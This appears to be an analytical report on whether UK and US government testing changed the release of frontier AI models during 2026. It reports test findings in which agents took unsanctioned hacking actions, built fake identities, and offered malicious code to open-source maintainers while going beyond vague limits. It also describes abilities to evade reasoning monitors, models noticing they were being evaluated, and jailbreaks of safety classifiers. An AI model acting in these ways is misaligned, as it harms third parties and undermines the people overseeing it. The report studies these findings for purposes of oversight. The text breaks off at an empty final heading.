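UK AISI had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. After the announcement, AISI published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model solved expert-level capture-the-flag tasks 73% of the time. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

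The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because it had no human defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it a way in. The model failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office network that leads to the equipment, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

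Anthropic restricted its model before UK AISI published its result, but testers with early access normally report to the developer first, so Anthropic may have known by 7 April that a government team had watched the model take over a network. UK AISI does not say when it reported to Anthropic, and it does not claim any part in the decision. I think Anthropic more likely relied on its own results, because it had the model before anyone else and could run similar tests.

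Whether or not the test affected the release, it served the institute's original purpose of informing the government and the public. A company that calls its product too powerful to sell is also advertising it, so outsiders had reason to want a second opinion. Stephenson Harwood describes the institute's task as finding out whether the model was a step change, without judging Anthropic's motives. UK AISI had tracked models' hacking skill since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models. It found a real advance with clear limits, and it advised organisations to maintain basics such as security updates and access controls.

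The restricted release also gave the testers more time. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Anthropic was still restricting access to the model, so these results could have affected a wider launch, but they supported its existing decision to limit the release.

### GPT-5.5

In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 broadly and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, though the two models did about equally well on UK AISI's tests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average scores on expert-level tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones. UK AISI first reported two successes in ten attempts and later three.

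These results are too close to rank the two leading models. Mythos Preview had scored 73% on expert-level tasks in the institute's tests a few weeks earlier, and the models' success counts, two and three, differ by a single attempt.

UK AISI gave the two models nearly the same scores within weeks of each other, but Anthropic released its model to selected partners and OpenAI released its model to the general public. The difference more likely comes from the companies' own policies than from UK AISI's capability results, since similar results would be expected to lead to similar choices about access. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February, when it first released a model that it treated as "High" in hacking ability. It relied on safeguards to make a capable model fit for general sale, while Anthropic relied mainly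 on choosing its customers.

OpenAI's approach may have been sound. The scores measure what GPT-5.5 could do when testers directed it to attack a network, not how much of that help an ordinary customer could get. The two models may also have differed in ways the tests did not measure. For example, Anthropic may have had evidence about Mythos Preview's ability to find unknown flaws in well-protected software. The newer checkpoint also turned out to be clearly stronger than GPT-5.5 on the simulated networks. The comparison is imperfect, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a high government score leads to a restricted release.

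### From an accident to a new test

Most of UK AISI's hacking tests measure whether a model can carry out an attack when asked. In the summer of 2026, the institute also documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during its own testing, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In the worst case, The Indian Express reported, an agent invented online identities to pose as a human while it sought approval to run malicious code on a live website.

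Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, told the newspaper that the actions had failed and that the public could not use the versions the institute had tested. This is somewhat reassuring about the products on sale, but it also makes the finding harder for a developer to act on, because the developer must first find out whether the released version, with its protections, would do the same thing.

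UK AISI then built a safer test of this behaviour. The model gets a difficult hacking exercise that it has already failed several times, and finds that someone seems to have left its internet connection on by accident. It could try to solve the exercise by attacking outsiders, such as volunteers who maintain free software. Other AI models generate simulated responses to all its commands, so it cannot reach any real person or system. GPT-6 Astra took this test before its launch.

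### OpenAI's own rating of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had been restricting Astra for weeks before the model launched. In August the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest level in its policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI's engineers had based this assessment on recent cybersecurity tests, and the company also cited expert assessments.

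On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating. A model is Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's experts had set Astra to attack a widely used browser and an operating system, supervising it but giving it no ideas. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break the official version. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

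The release changed in several ways as a result:

- OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks.
- The rollout began on 3 September with some cybersecurity customers, and other paying customers were to follow. Users of the free version and the cheapest plan got no access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.
- Only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced hacking work at first. Vetted defenders would follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue.
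- OpenAI added a monitoring system that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause a task that seems to go beyond what the user wanted.

OpenAI attributes these measures to its own rating and to a July incident in which two other models it was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Path to Astra* does not name any government tester. The outside hacking tests described in the system card came from Irregular, a private security firm. Irregular reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real products, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

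OpenAI's own test changed when Astra came out, who could use it and how the company protected it. Government testers may have reached the same view in private, but OpenAI's public reasoning does not depend on their findings.

### What UK AISI found in Astra

OpenAI published UK AISI's findings in the system card on launch day, so it had them before release. The institute ran its new test 499 times with instructions that did not say whether the internet was off limits. Astra attacked outsiders in 60 of these runs, or 12%. It wrote malicious code and offered it to a software project, created false identities, and in some cases made honest contributions first to win the maintainers' trust. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out the internet, Astra attacked outsiders in two of 500 runs.

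UK AISI published its own report on 28 September and summarised it as showing that Astra made such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

The findings are awkward for OpenAI because it presented Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning more likely to do what its users intend. Gooding called the comparison "unintentionally comical" in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. But OpenAI had evidence from its own test, in which it gave each model a nearly impossible hacking task and placed a tempting but forbidden system nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into that system in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

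Both results may be right. OpenAI's evidence mainly concerns whether a model respects explicit restrictions. Astra also did well on UK AISI's test when the restriction was explicit, but it did badly when it had to work out the limits itself. It often considered those limits in its reasoning and then crossed them anyway. It asked the user for permission in 81% of cases, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. This weakness matters in practice because a customer who leaves an agent to work overnight will rarely have listed everything it must not do.

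The main reason to doubt the finding is that Astra often suspected the environment was simulated and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in it. A model that attacks only targets it knows to be fake is much less dangerous. UK AISI replied that in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before attacking it. Such a belief is therefore a poor safeguard, but the institute conceded that it did not yet know how much the belief had influenced Astra.

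OpenAI lists no change that followed from the finding. Its new monitoring system might well catch such attacks, but OpenAI announced the system two days before publishing the system card and says it grew out of one for its own internal use of Astra. UK AISI may have strengthened the case for the monitor, but OpenAI credits its own experience.

### Could the monitor be trusted?

UK AISI also tested whether Astra had abilities that would help it evade this sort of monitoring. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning is less useful if the model can do without written reasoning or can choose what to write. Without writing down any reasoning, Astra had a 50% chance of solving mathematics problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems during training. When the testers told the models to follow a rule about how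 they reasoned, Astra obeyed in 93% of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%.

The institute concluded that Astra had abilities that could let it evade a monitor, but did not test whether it could do so. That question stayed unanswered because the short testing window kept the institute from completing the tests of the model working as an agent, which would have been the most relevant. OpenAI's own tests supported the same conclusion, and the company said openly that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It launched the model because it considered good behaviour the main protection and monitoring a second layer. UK AISI's test of out-of-scope attacks had raised doubts about that main protection.

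Two details in the system card come closest to a practical consequence of the testing. OpenAI says it has no current plans to let customers run Astra with its reasoning switched off, and in the same paragraph refers readers to UK AISI's results on that mode, but it does not say the results led to the decision. UK AISI also found that summaries of the model's reasoning, which outside monitors depend on, were missing for up to 80% of the material in long simulated attacks. The institute wrote about what would happen "if this remains the case", so it had not seen a fix before launch, though the fault sounds like one engineers could repair.

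In 2025 the institute's best-documented contribution was to find jailbreaks that OpenAI then patched. In Astra's system card, OpenAI describes jailbreak tests by its own staff and four private organisations, and a check of the biological safeguards by SecureBio, a biosecurity group, but mentions no government tester in that section. UK AISI may have tested these safeguards without publishing the results, but the public record of its work on Astra is about the model's behaviour, which takes longer to correct than a classifier.

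### Tests for sabotage

UK AISI separately tests whether a model would sabotage AI safety research. The model helps with safety research inside a simulated AI company and has opportunities to spoil the work. The institute published an update on the method in April 2026. In November 2025 it had published results from earlier alignment tests on three Claude models, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

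Astra did not sabotage the research in any run where nobody had prompted it to, and it very rarely refused to help. A reassuring result like this gives a developer no reason to change a launch. At most it makes the developer more confident in going ahead, which an outsider would not see.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test a nearly final version of Astra. It found that the model mentioned being under evaluation in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and in 51% at the highest. Apollo therefore concluded that low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra in either direction. UK AISI also warned that models may behave differently outside a simulation.

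### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released the original Astra despite UK AISI's findings, but shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own internal tests. This doesn't establish that OpenAI acts on its own results and ignores the government's, because the internal tests may have measured something else, or the newer model may have done worse. Shelving the newer model was also commercially easier, since the original Astra was already on sale and customers would miss out only on an improvement.

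UK AISI may have contributed to the decision. By early September at the latest, OpenAI had learned from the institute's findings that Astra went out of bounds when its instructions were vague, and this could have led the company to test the next version harder. However, the decision itself was based on OpenAI's own tests. The case shows that OpenAI was willing to withhold a model because of test results, so a government finding could in principle have the same effect.

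OpenAI moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra, and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

### October to December

Claude Mythos 5.1, launched in September, was the first Anthropic model that UK AISI had been unable to test before release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. In October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports no results, so the announcement is evidence only of access.

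On 1 December UK AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the institute's hardest test so far at the first attempt, in just over five hours. The test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, had taken the institute five months to build. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs. The original GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated technical problem stopped the last, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Narayan said the government had not expected any model to solve the test until the following year, according to CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

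Like the earlier simulations, Zero Energy had no human defenders, and the models ran without their usual safeguards. The result is better evidence of what an attacker could do with an unprotected model than with the product OpenAI sells. It came out two weeks after the GPT-6.2 system card and three months after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. The institute may have told OpenAI earlier, but the result surprised the institute enough that OpenAI probably did not consider it when planning the original Astra's release.

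Zero Energy separates the Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol, but it cannot show how much better GPT-6.2 Astra is than GPT-6 Astra, because both succeeded in every run they finished. UK AISI had warned in April that networks without defences would soon be too easy. If a harder test takes another five months to build, a developer may release one or two stronger models before the institute can measure the difference. The developer would then have to decide how to restrict them based on its own evidence.

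### Did the results come first?

The table sets the public results beside the releases.

| Model | What shipped | UK AISI's public result | Reason for the restriction or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected partners only, from 7 April | After the announcement: finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts | Anthropic considered it too powerful for general release |
| GPT-5.5 | Broad release in April | Around the end of April: finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, later given as 3 | No comparable restriction |
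| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Approved partners only, from 1 September | None, as the institute had no access | Security and safety concerns |
| GPT-6 Astra | Staged release from 3 September, with limits on hacking work | On launch day, in OpenAI's system card, and on 28 September | OpenAI's Critical rating and the Hugging Face incident |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | None | OpenAI's internal tests |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | System card published 17 November | 1 December: solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs | None identified |

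The table leaves out GPT-5.6. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* that in June OpenAI delayed the model's public launch at the US government's request.

Anthropic gave both Mythos models only to chosen partners, although UK AISI had tested the earlier one and had never seen the later one, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic evidently did not need a British finding to restrict a model. But American testers had access to Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro, so this comparison does not rule out that CAISI influenced the decision. Anthropic may also have continued a policy that a British finding had helped to create in April.

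That last possibility is the best argument that the institute mattered more than the dates suggest. UK AISI had been measuring hacking skill since 2023, and both companies had worked closely with its staff. Developers may have learned from it which abilities to worry about and how to test for them, so earlier government work could have contributed a good deal to restrictions that followed internal tests. I find this plausible, but it describes a general influence on how companies judge their models and does not show that a government test led to any particular restriction in the table.

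## Two launches the US government altered in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government openly changed two releases. It forced Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after their launch. Two weeks later it persuaded OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers first. These changes were far larger than any that visibly followed an institute's test in 2024 or 2025. But the action against Anthropic began with a report from Amazon, and the Commerce Department carried it out under export law. CAISI's documented role was to test Fable 5's old and new safeguards.

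### What testers knew when Fable 5 launched

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 went to the partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software, with its hacking safeguards removed. Fable 5 went to the general public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes classifiers that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry and redirect them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously and acknowledged that they would catch some harmless requests, but expected them to be triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

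The public release depended on these classifiers, because the underlying model was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public in April. UK AISI had tested early checkpoints of Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reproduces its findings. The model finished The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, in six of ten attempts, the same rate as Mythos Preview. It also reached step 21 of 23 in Doing Life, a newer simulation that adds basic defences such as antivirus software and that no model had finished.

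UK AISI also attacked the final version of Fable 5's hacking safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to carry out a whole one. The institute described these results as interim and the product of "a compressed testing window", and it was still testing when Anthropic launched the model. It also warned against comparing these times with those for other models, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

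Other testers got less far:

- A public bug bounty drew about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of work, against similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. It produced two narrow jailbreaks and no universal one.
- A private competition on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.
- Trajectory Labs, a private firm, needed five days to adapt one of its attacks to the launch version of the safeguards. It found no universal jailbreak.
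- Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of its tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8.

Anthropic therefore had good evidence that its new safeguards were stronger than its old ones, and British evidence that skilled attackers could partly bypass the new ones in two or three days. It disclosed both findings and launched on schedule. In response to the British finding, it planned to keep improving the safeguards and working with UK AISI after the release.

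The US government's role in these tests is less clear. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published three days later, says that the company worked with "the US government", UK AISI and others to attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. It does not name the American agency or describe its findings. The system card lists UK AISI, several private firms and one unnamed partner as testers of the safeguards. CAISI is the most likely American tester because it has an agreement with Anthropic, but the statement does not confirm this.

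### The order of 12 June

Amazon offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Its researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites Politico as reporting that Amazon took its concerns to senior officials on 11 June. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and President Trump soon approved the decision to cut off access. Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* attributes this account to the Wall Street Journal.

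One of Politico's sources said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, officials sought an outside test, but they got it from a company after the launch. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security.

Officials first tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, for nearly 24 hours according to administration sources. A source close to Anthropic told Fortune that the company suddenly got 90 minutes to remove the model and had heard nothing beforehand of a threat to national security. Both accounts may be true if officials spent most of the day arguing about the bypass and set the deadline at the end. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the bypass was narrow, but the two sides did not agree.

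The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on Friday afternoon. It required the company to get permission before any foreign national in any country, including its own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Officials had been requesting this complete withdrawal since the day before.

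### The reasons officials gave

According to Anthropic, the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. The public learned the government's reasons mainly through the press, often from unnamed officials.

Officials mainly worried that criminals or hostile states would get past the safeguards and use the hacking skills those safeguards block. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that Amazon's findings convinced officials such jailbreaks were about to happen. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China had already used Amazon's technique. How officials reached that view is unclear. Anthropic disputed it, saying that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their talks and that the company blocks use of its products from inside China.

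Officials also complained to Axios that Anthropic had ignored the spirit of the 2 June executive order by launching before the government had set up the body that would handle such releases. One said, "They screwed us." The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, which relays these remarks, describes that body as a clearinghouse that could have approved the release. Anthropic describes the order's clearinghouse as a place to share information on software vulnerabilities. Either way, the complaint is weak. The order was voluntary, and on 9 June, a week after it was issued, Anthropic had no finished procedure to follow.

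The same officials accused Anthropic of knowing that a jailbreak could occur. Anthropic had already disclosed this in the system card, where it called breaking the safeguards extremely difficult but possible and reported UK AISI's partial success.

The order's coverage of Mythos 5 is easier to explain by a concern about foreign access than by the bypass alone. Some Glasswing partners were outside the United States, and export rules govern foreign access. The partners already had the model without its hacking safeguards, so they had nothing to bypass.

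Anthropic had already clashed with the government earlier in the year, when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the defence secretary labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge blocked the resulting restrictions, and the government appealed, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. This does not prove that the June order was retaliation, but officials who already distrusted a company would probably need less evidence to act against it. The remark to Axios was also about trust rather than how dangerous the model was.

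### Whether the bypass justified a recall

Anthropic's main reply was that weaker models could do the same thing. It repeated the work in Amazon's report using other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could also produce the report's single exploit demonstration. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could therefore have got the same help from another model.

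The company had an interest in this result, but others supported its argument. More than 100 security experts and technology executives signed an open letter asking Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director to lift the controls. They argued that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were good at finding flaws, but not uniquely so, and that the order took a useful tool away from defenders. One signatory, Katie Moussouris of the firm Luta Security, had read Amazon's report.

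Officials could answer that the jailbreak mattered even though its output was harmless, because someone who gets past a safeguard to obtain something trivial may, with more work, obtain something dangerous the same way. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) addresses this by explaining how the company sets its classifiers. They block plainly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and some that are probably innocent, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. A jailbreak can unblock requests in the margin without unblocking dangerous ones. Anthropic says that Amazon's technique did only this, and that the company had made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

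Testers can investigate whether Amazon's technique could have been extended, but that takes time. UK AISI had needed about two days to develop its own jailbreak from single answers into partial attacks. The government issued its order about one day after Amazon's warning. A short suspension while experts examined the technique would have been a defensible precaution. Anthropic's account describes a less careful process, in which officials had offered only spoken evidence of the bypass when the order took effect.

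UK AISI's finding looks more serious than Amazon's in at least one respect, because its testers sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of an attack. Amazon's researchers, as Anthropic describes their report, got the model to find flaws and to demonstrate how to exploit one of them. UK AISI's finding had been public since 9 June, in a system card of more than 300 pages. Officials who knew of it would have had a better argument than the one they reportedly used, but Anthropic did not draw their attention to it. Anthropic accurately stated that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, but left out the progress towards one that it had reported in its launch post three days earlier.

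### Doubts about the legal basis

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls against AI models and advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that the order also raised the question of whether export law can regulate access to a model at all. Export law clearly covers a machine or a technical drawing that crosses a border. It fits less well when a foreign customer gets answers from Fable 5 over the internet while the model stays on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control. Anthropic complied, and the department lifted the controls after 18 days, so the episode did not settle the question.

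Some critics who accept the department's authority still objected to how the department used it. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration there under President George W. Bush, called the policy "ad hoc, transactional". He noted that the bureau that stopped Fable 5 was also letting companies sell advanced AI chips to China in return for a share of the proceeds. The two decisions are hard to reconcile if the purpose was to keep dangerous hacking ability away from China.

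Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute, through a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. But it objected to the threshold, arguing that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could launch anything. That seems right for the technology of 2026, since testers had found some way past the safeguards of every system they examined closely.

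### How the two models came back

Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June the government approved its use by a set of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Anthropic describes no repair to the model, but the list of users had changed. Foreign partners who had been entitled to use it on 9 June still had to wait while the company and the government discussed their access.

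The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic had trained the classifier while "working closely with the government" and says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. CyberScoop reported the figure as 99.9%, which is more than Anthropic claims. The figure applies only to that technique, not to close variants of it.

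The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and debugging, though Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. Security professionals had already complained that Fable 5 blocked much of their defensive work. When the classifier flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Software developers who connect to the model directly get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback, according to the system card.

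Opus 4.8 is among the models that Anthropic says could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report without any bypass. The classifier can therefore redirect a request from Fable 5 to a model that will do what Amazon's researchers had made Fable 5 do. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the fix removed very little demonstrated danger. The best reason for making it is that it may have blocked the first step toward something worse.

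Anthropic also made four promises to the government, which may matter more for later launches than the classifier does:

- Government partners will get earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Anthropic's staff will work alongside the testers.
- The company will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
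- It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint research.
- It will help to develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June cited Anthropic's pledge to "proactively deter and address security risks" and its agreement to work on protocols for future models. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to settle. It had filed for a stock-market listing at the start of June, and Bove notes that an open conflict with the administration, or the fear that officials might switch off its models again, could interfere with the listing.

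The first promise could correct the weakness UK AISI described, since testers who get the safeguards earlier can finish their attacks before the launch. However, Anthropic made the promise to "designated government partners" in the United States and set no minimum period. Consistent with that wording, American testers had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 in September and British testers did not.

Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score how serious a jailbreak is. The draft has four criteria: how much more the jailbreak lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison is right. Its scores on the other three would depend on details that the company has good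 reason to keep private. Anthropic later published its current thinking and asked for comments. The scale could help government testers a good deal, because they have never stated in their reports what should follow from a bad result. At present it commits only companies, and Anthropic would be scoring jailbreaks of its own products.

### What CAISI contributed

According to press accounts of the order, the president, the Treasury secretary, the Commerce Department and other White House officials took part in the decision. The accounts do not name CAISI as a participant. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so someone may have asked its staff about Amazon's report on 11 or 12 June, but there is no public evidence of this.

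In its account of Fable 5's return, Anthropic wrote that CAISI researchers had tested both the earlier and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's wording, and a company that has just recovered its main product will tend to report the verdict in the most flattering way. But misquoting the department that had shut the model down would be risky, so the substance is probably correct.

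If Anthropic's account is correct, the verdict is hard to reconcile with the order, because CAISI apparently thought well of the safeguards that the department had treated as a danger to national security. Anthropic does not say when CAISI tested them. If the test came before 9 June, the department acted despite its own experts' favourable view or without consulting them. If it came after 12 June, the department shut down the model before asking its experts.

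CAISI may have had more influence on the decision to lift the controls. Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", which implies a technical review, and officials would have wanted someone other than Anthropic to confirm that the new classifier worked. Ghaffary and Eastland report that the key was convincing the White House that attackers would find it harder to get around the safeguards. A favourable test would have helped, but so would the company's four promises, since Lutnick dwelt on such commitments in his letter. No official has said publicly that the department lifted the controls because of CAISI's results, so it is unclear whether the test decided the matter or supported a settlement the two sides had already reached.

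### GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced its three GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, the day the government allowed Mythos 5 back. The strongest is Sol. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says the company had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch. It says that, at the government's request, OpenAI was starting with a small group of trusted partners and would release the models more widely in the following weeks.

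Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the choice of partners. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government which partners were taking part, which could mean that OpenAI chose them itself. Ghaffary and Eastland report that the administration approved them. If so, officials decided who could use the model first. The order of 2 June gives them that role only if the developer invites it. OpenAI described the preview as a temporary step while the agencies designed the order's procedure.

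Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* reports the general release, which came on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The government clearly changed who could use GPT-5.6 and when. Developers rarely admit that anyone else influenced a launch, but OpenAI named the government as the source of the restriction on the day it took effect.

OpenAI might have released GPT-5.6 in stages anyway, because it had its own reasons for caution. It had judged that Sol was below the "Critical" level of hacking ability because, in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete working attack on its own. However, OpenAI said such thresholds cannot capture every way of using a model, and it cited this uncertainty as a reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release. It probably would not have chosen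 such a narrow first stage, because in the same post it objected that this kind of government process "keeps the best tools" from users and defenders and should not become the long-term default.

It is harder to tell whether a government test led to the request. OpenAI did not mention a test in its June post. Showing officials a model's capabilities might mean giving them access to it, or only presenting the company's own results. The evidence that officials did technical work comes mainly from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He said after the general release that the company had made "many changes" following a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and he called the government's technical capabilities "impressive".

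Axios does not identify the changes or the agency involved. The changes could have been fixes to safeguards that officials had bypassed, which would make this one of the most important effects of government testing so far. They could also have been adjustments to the list of partners, monitoring or the information that OpenAI shares. Some changes would have happened without the government, because OpenAI had planned to use the preview to reduce unnecessary blocks and continue its own tests with outside experts.

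Either CAISI or the NSA could plausibly have done the testing. CAISI had a 2024 agreement with OpenAI, and the June order had just given the NSA the leading role in cyber tests. On 30 June the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, thanked companies for cooperating on "advanced model access and guardrail testing", so the government was apparently testing safeguards that month. CBS News does not report which companies or agencies she meant.

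Altman's remark establishes much less than OpenAI's 2025 account of ChatGPT Agent, in which the company named the testers and said how many attacks it had patched. A similar account of GPT-5.6 would show whether the delay made the product safer.

The order against Anthropic probably made OpenAI more willing to agree to the request, which came while Fable 5 was still switched off. Ghaffary and Eastland describe OpenAI as acting under pressure. OpenAI itself called the preview the "strongest path to broader availability". It could reasonably have expected that refusing would lead to something worse than a two-week delay.

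### What part testing played

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted the government | Amazon's report of a bypass | OpenAI showed officials its plans and the models' capabilities |
| Form of the intervention | Export-control order from the Commerce Department | Request from the administration |
| Effect on access | Fable 5 off for everyone from 12 June to 1 July; Mythos 5 back for some US organisations on 26 June | Selected partners only from 26 June to 9 July |
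| Changes to safeguards | New classifier for Fable 5 | "Many changes", which Axios does not specify |
| CAISI's part | Tested the old and new safeguards of Fable 5 | Not established |

The testers who examined Fable 5 before launch had apparently not reported Amazon's technique, but this is a modest failure. Anthropic had said at launch that some jailbreaks would remain, and testers with a few days cannot find every narrow one. UK AISI had found a partial bypass that seems to have been broader than Amazon's.

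More seriously, nobody had agreed how bad a bypass must be to delay or stop a launch. Anthropic launched the model on 9 June while British testers were still extending their attack. On 12 June the US government shut it down over a bypass that, on the evidence so far, gave attackers nothing new. An agreed threshold might have delayed the launch or prevented the shutdown, or conceivably both.

The order also shows that political officials can act without the government's testers. CAISI would have had to try the same work on several other models, as Anthropic did, to learn whether Amazon's technique revealed anything special about Fable 5. A first answer should not take long, and officials would have learned from it whether they faced an emergency. Perhaps they asked for one and discounted it. But they acted about a day after Amazon's warning, and according to Anthropic, their letter gave no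 specific details of the security concern.

Yet the same authority gave testing an influence over release that it had lacked. While the controls lasted, Fable 5 could not return to the world market without the department's permission, and a bad result from CAISI would very likely have delayed its return further. CAISI had this influence only because the department's order had already stopped the model on other grounds.

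GPT-5.6 is the better candidate for a launch that government testing itself changed, because officials were involved before the general release and OpenAI says it made changes as a result. If those changes addressed weaknesses that CAISI or the NSA had found, the preview gave government testers the time before general release that UK AISI had lacked with Fable 5. Otherwise, the government delayed the model by up to two weeks based on what OpenAI had told it.

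Anthropic's promise of earlier access could make the next such dispute easier to judge. If CAISI had had access to Fable 5 and its safeguards for a month before launch, with Anthropic's engineers available to help, the officials who received Amazon's report on a Thursday could have asked CAISI to check it that afternoon.

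## What the unpublished tests allow one to conclude

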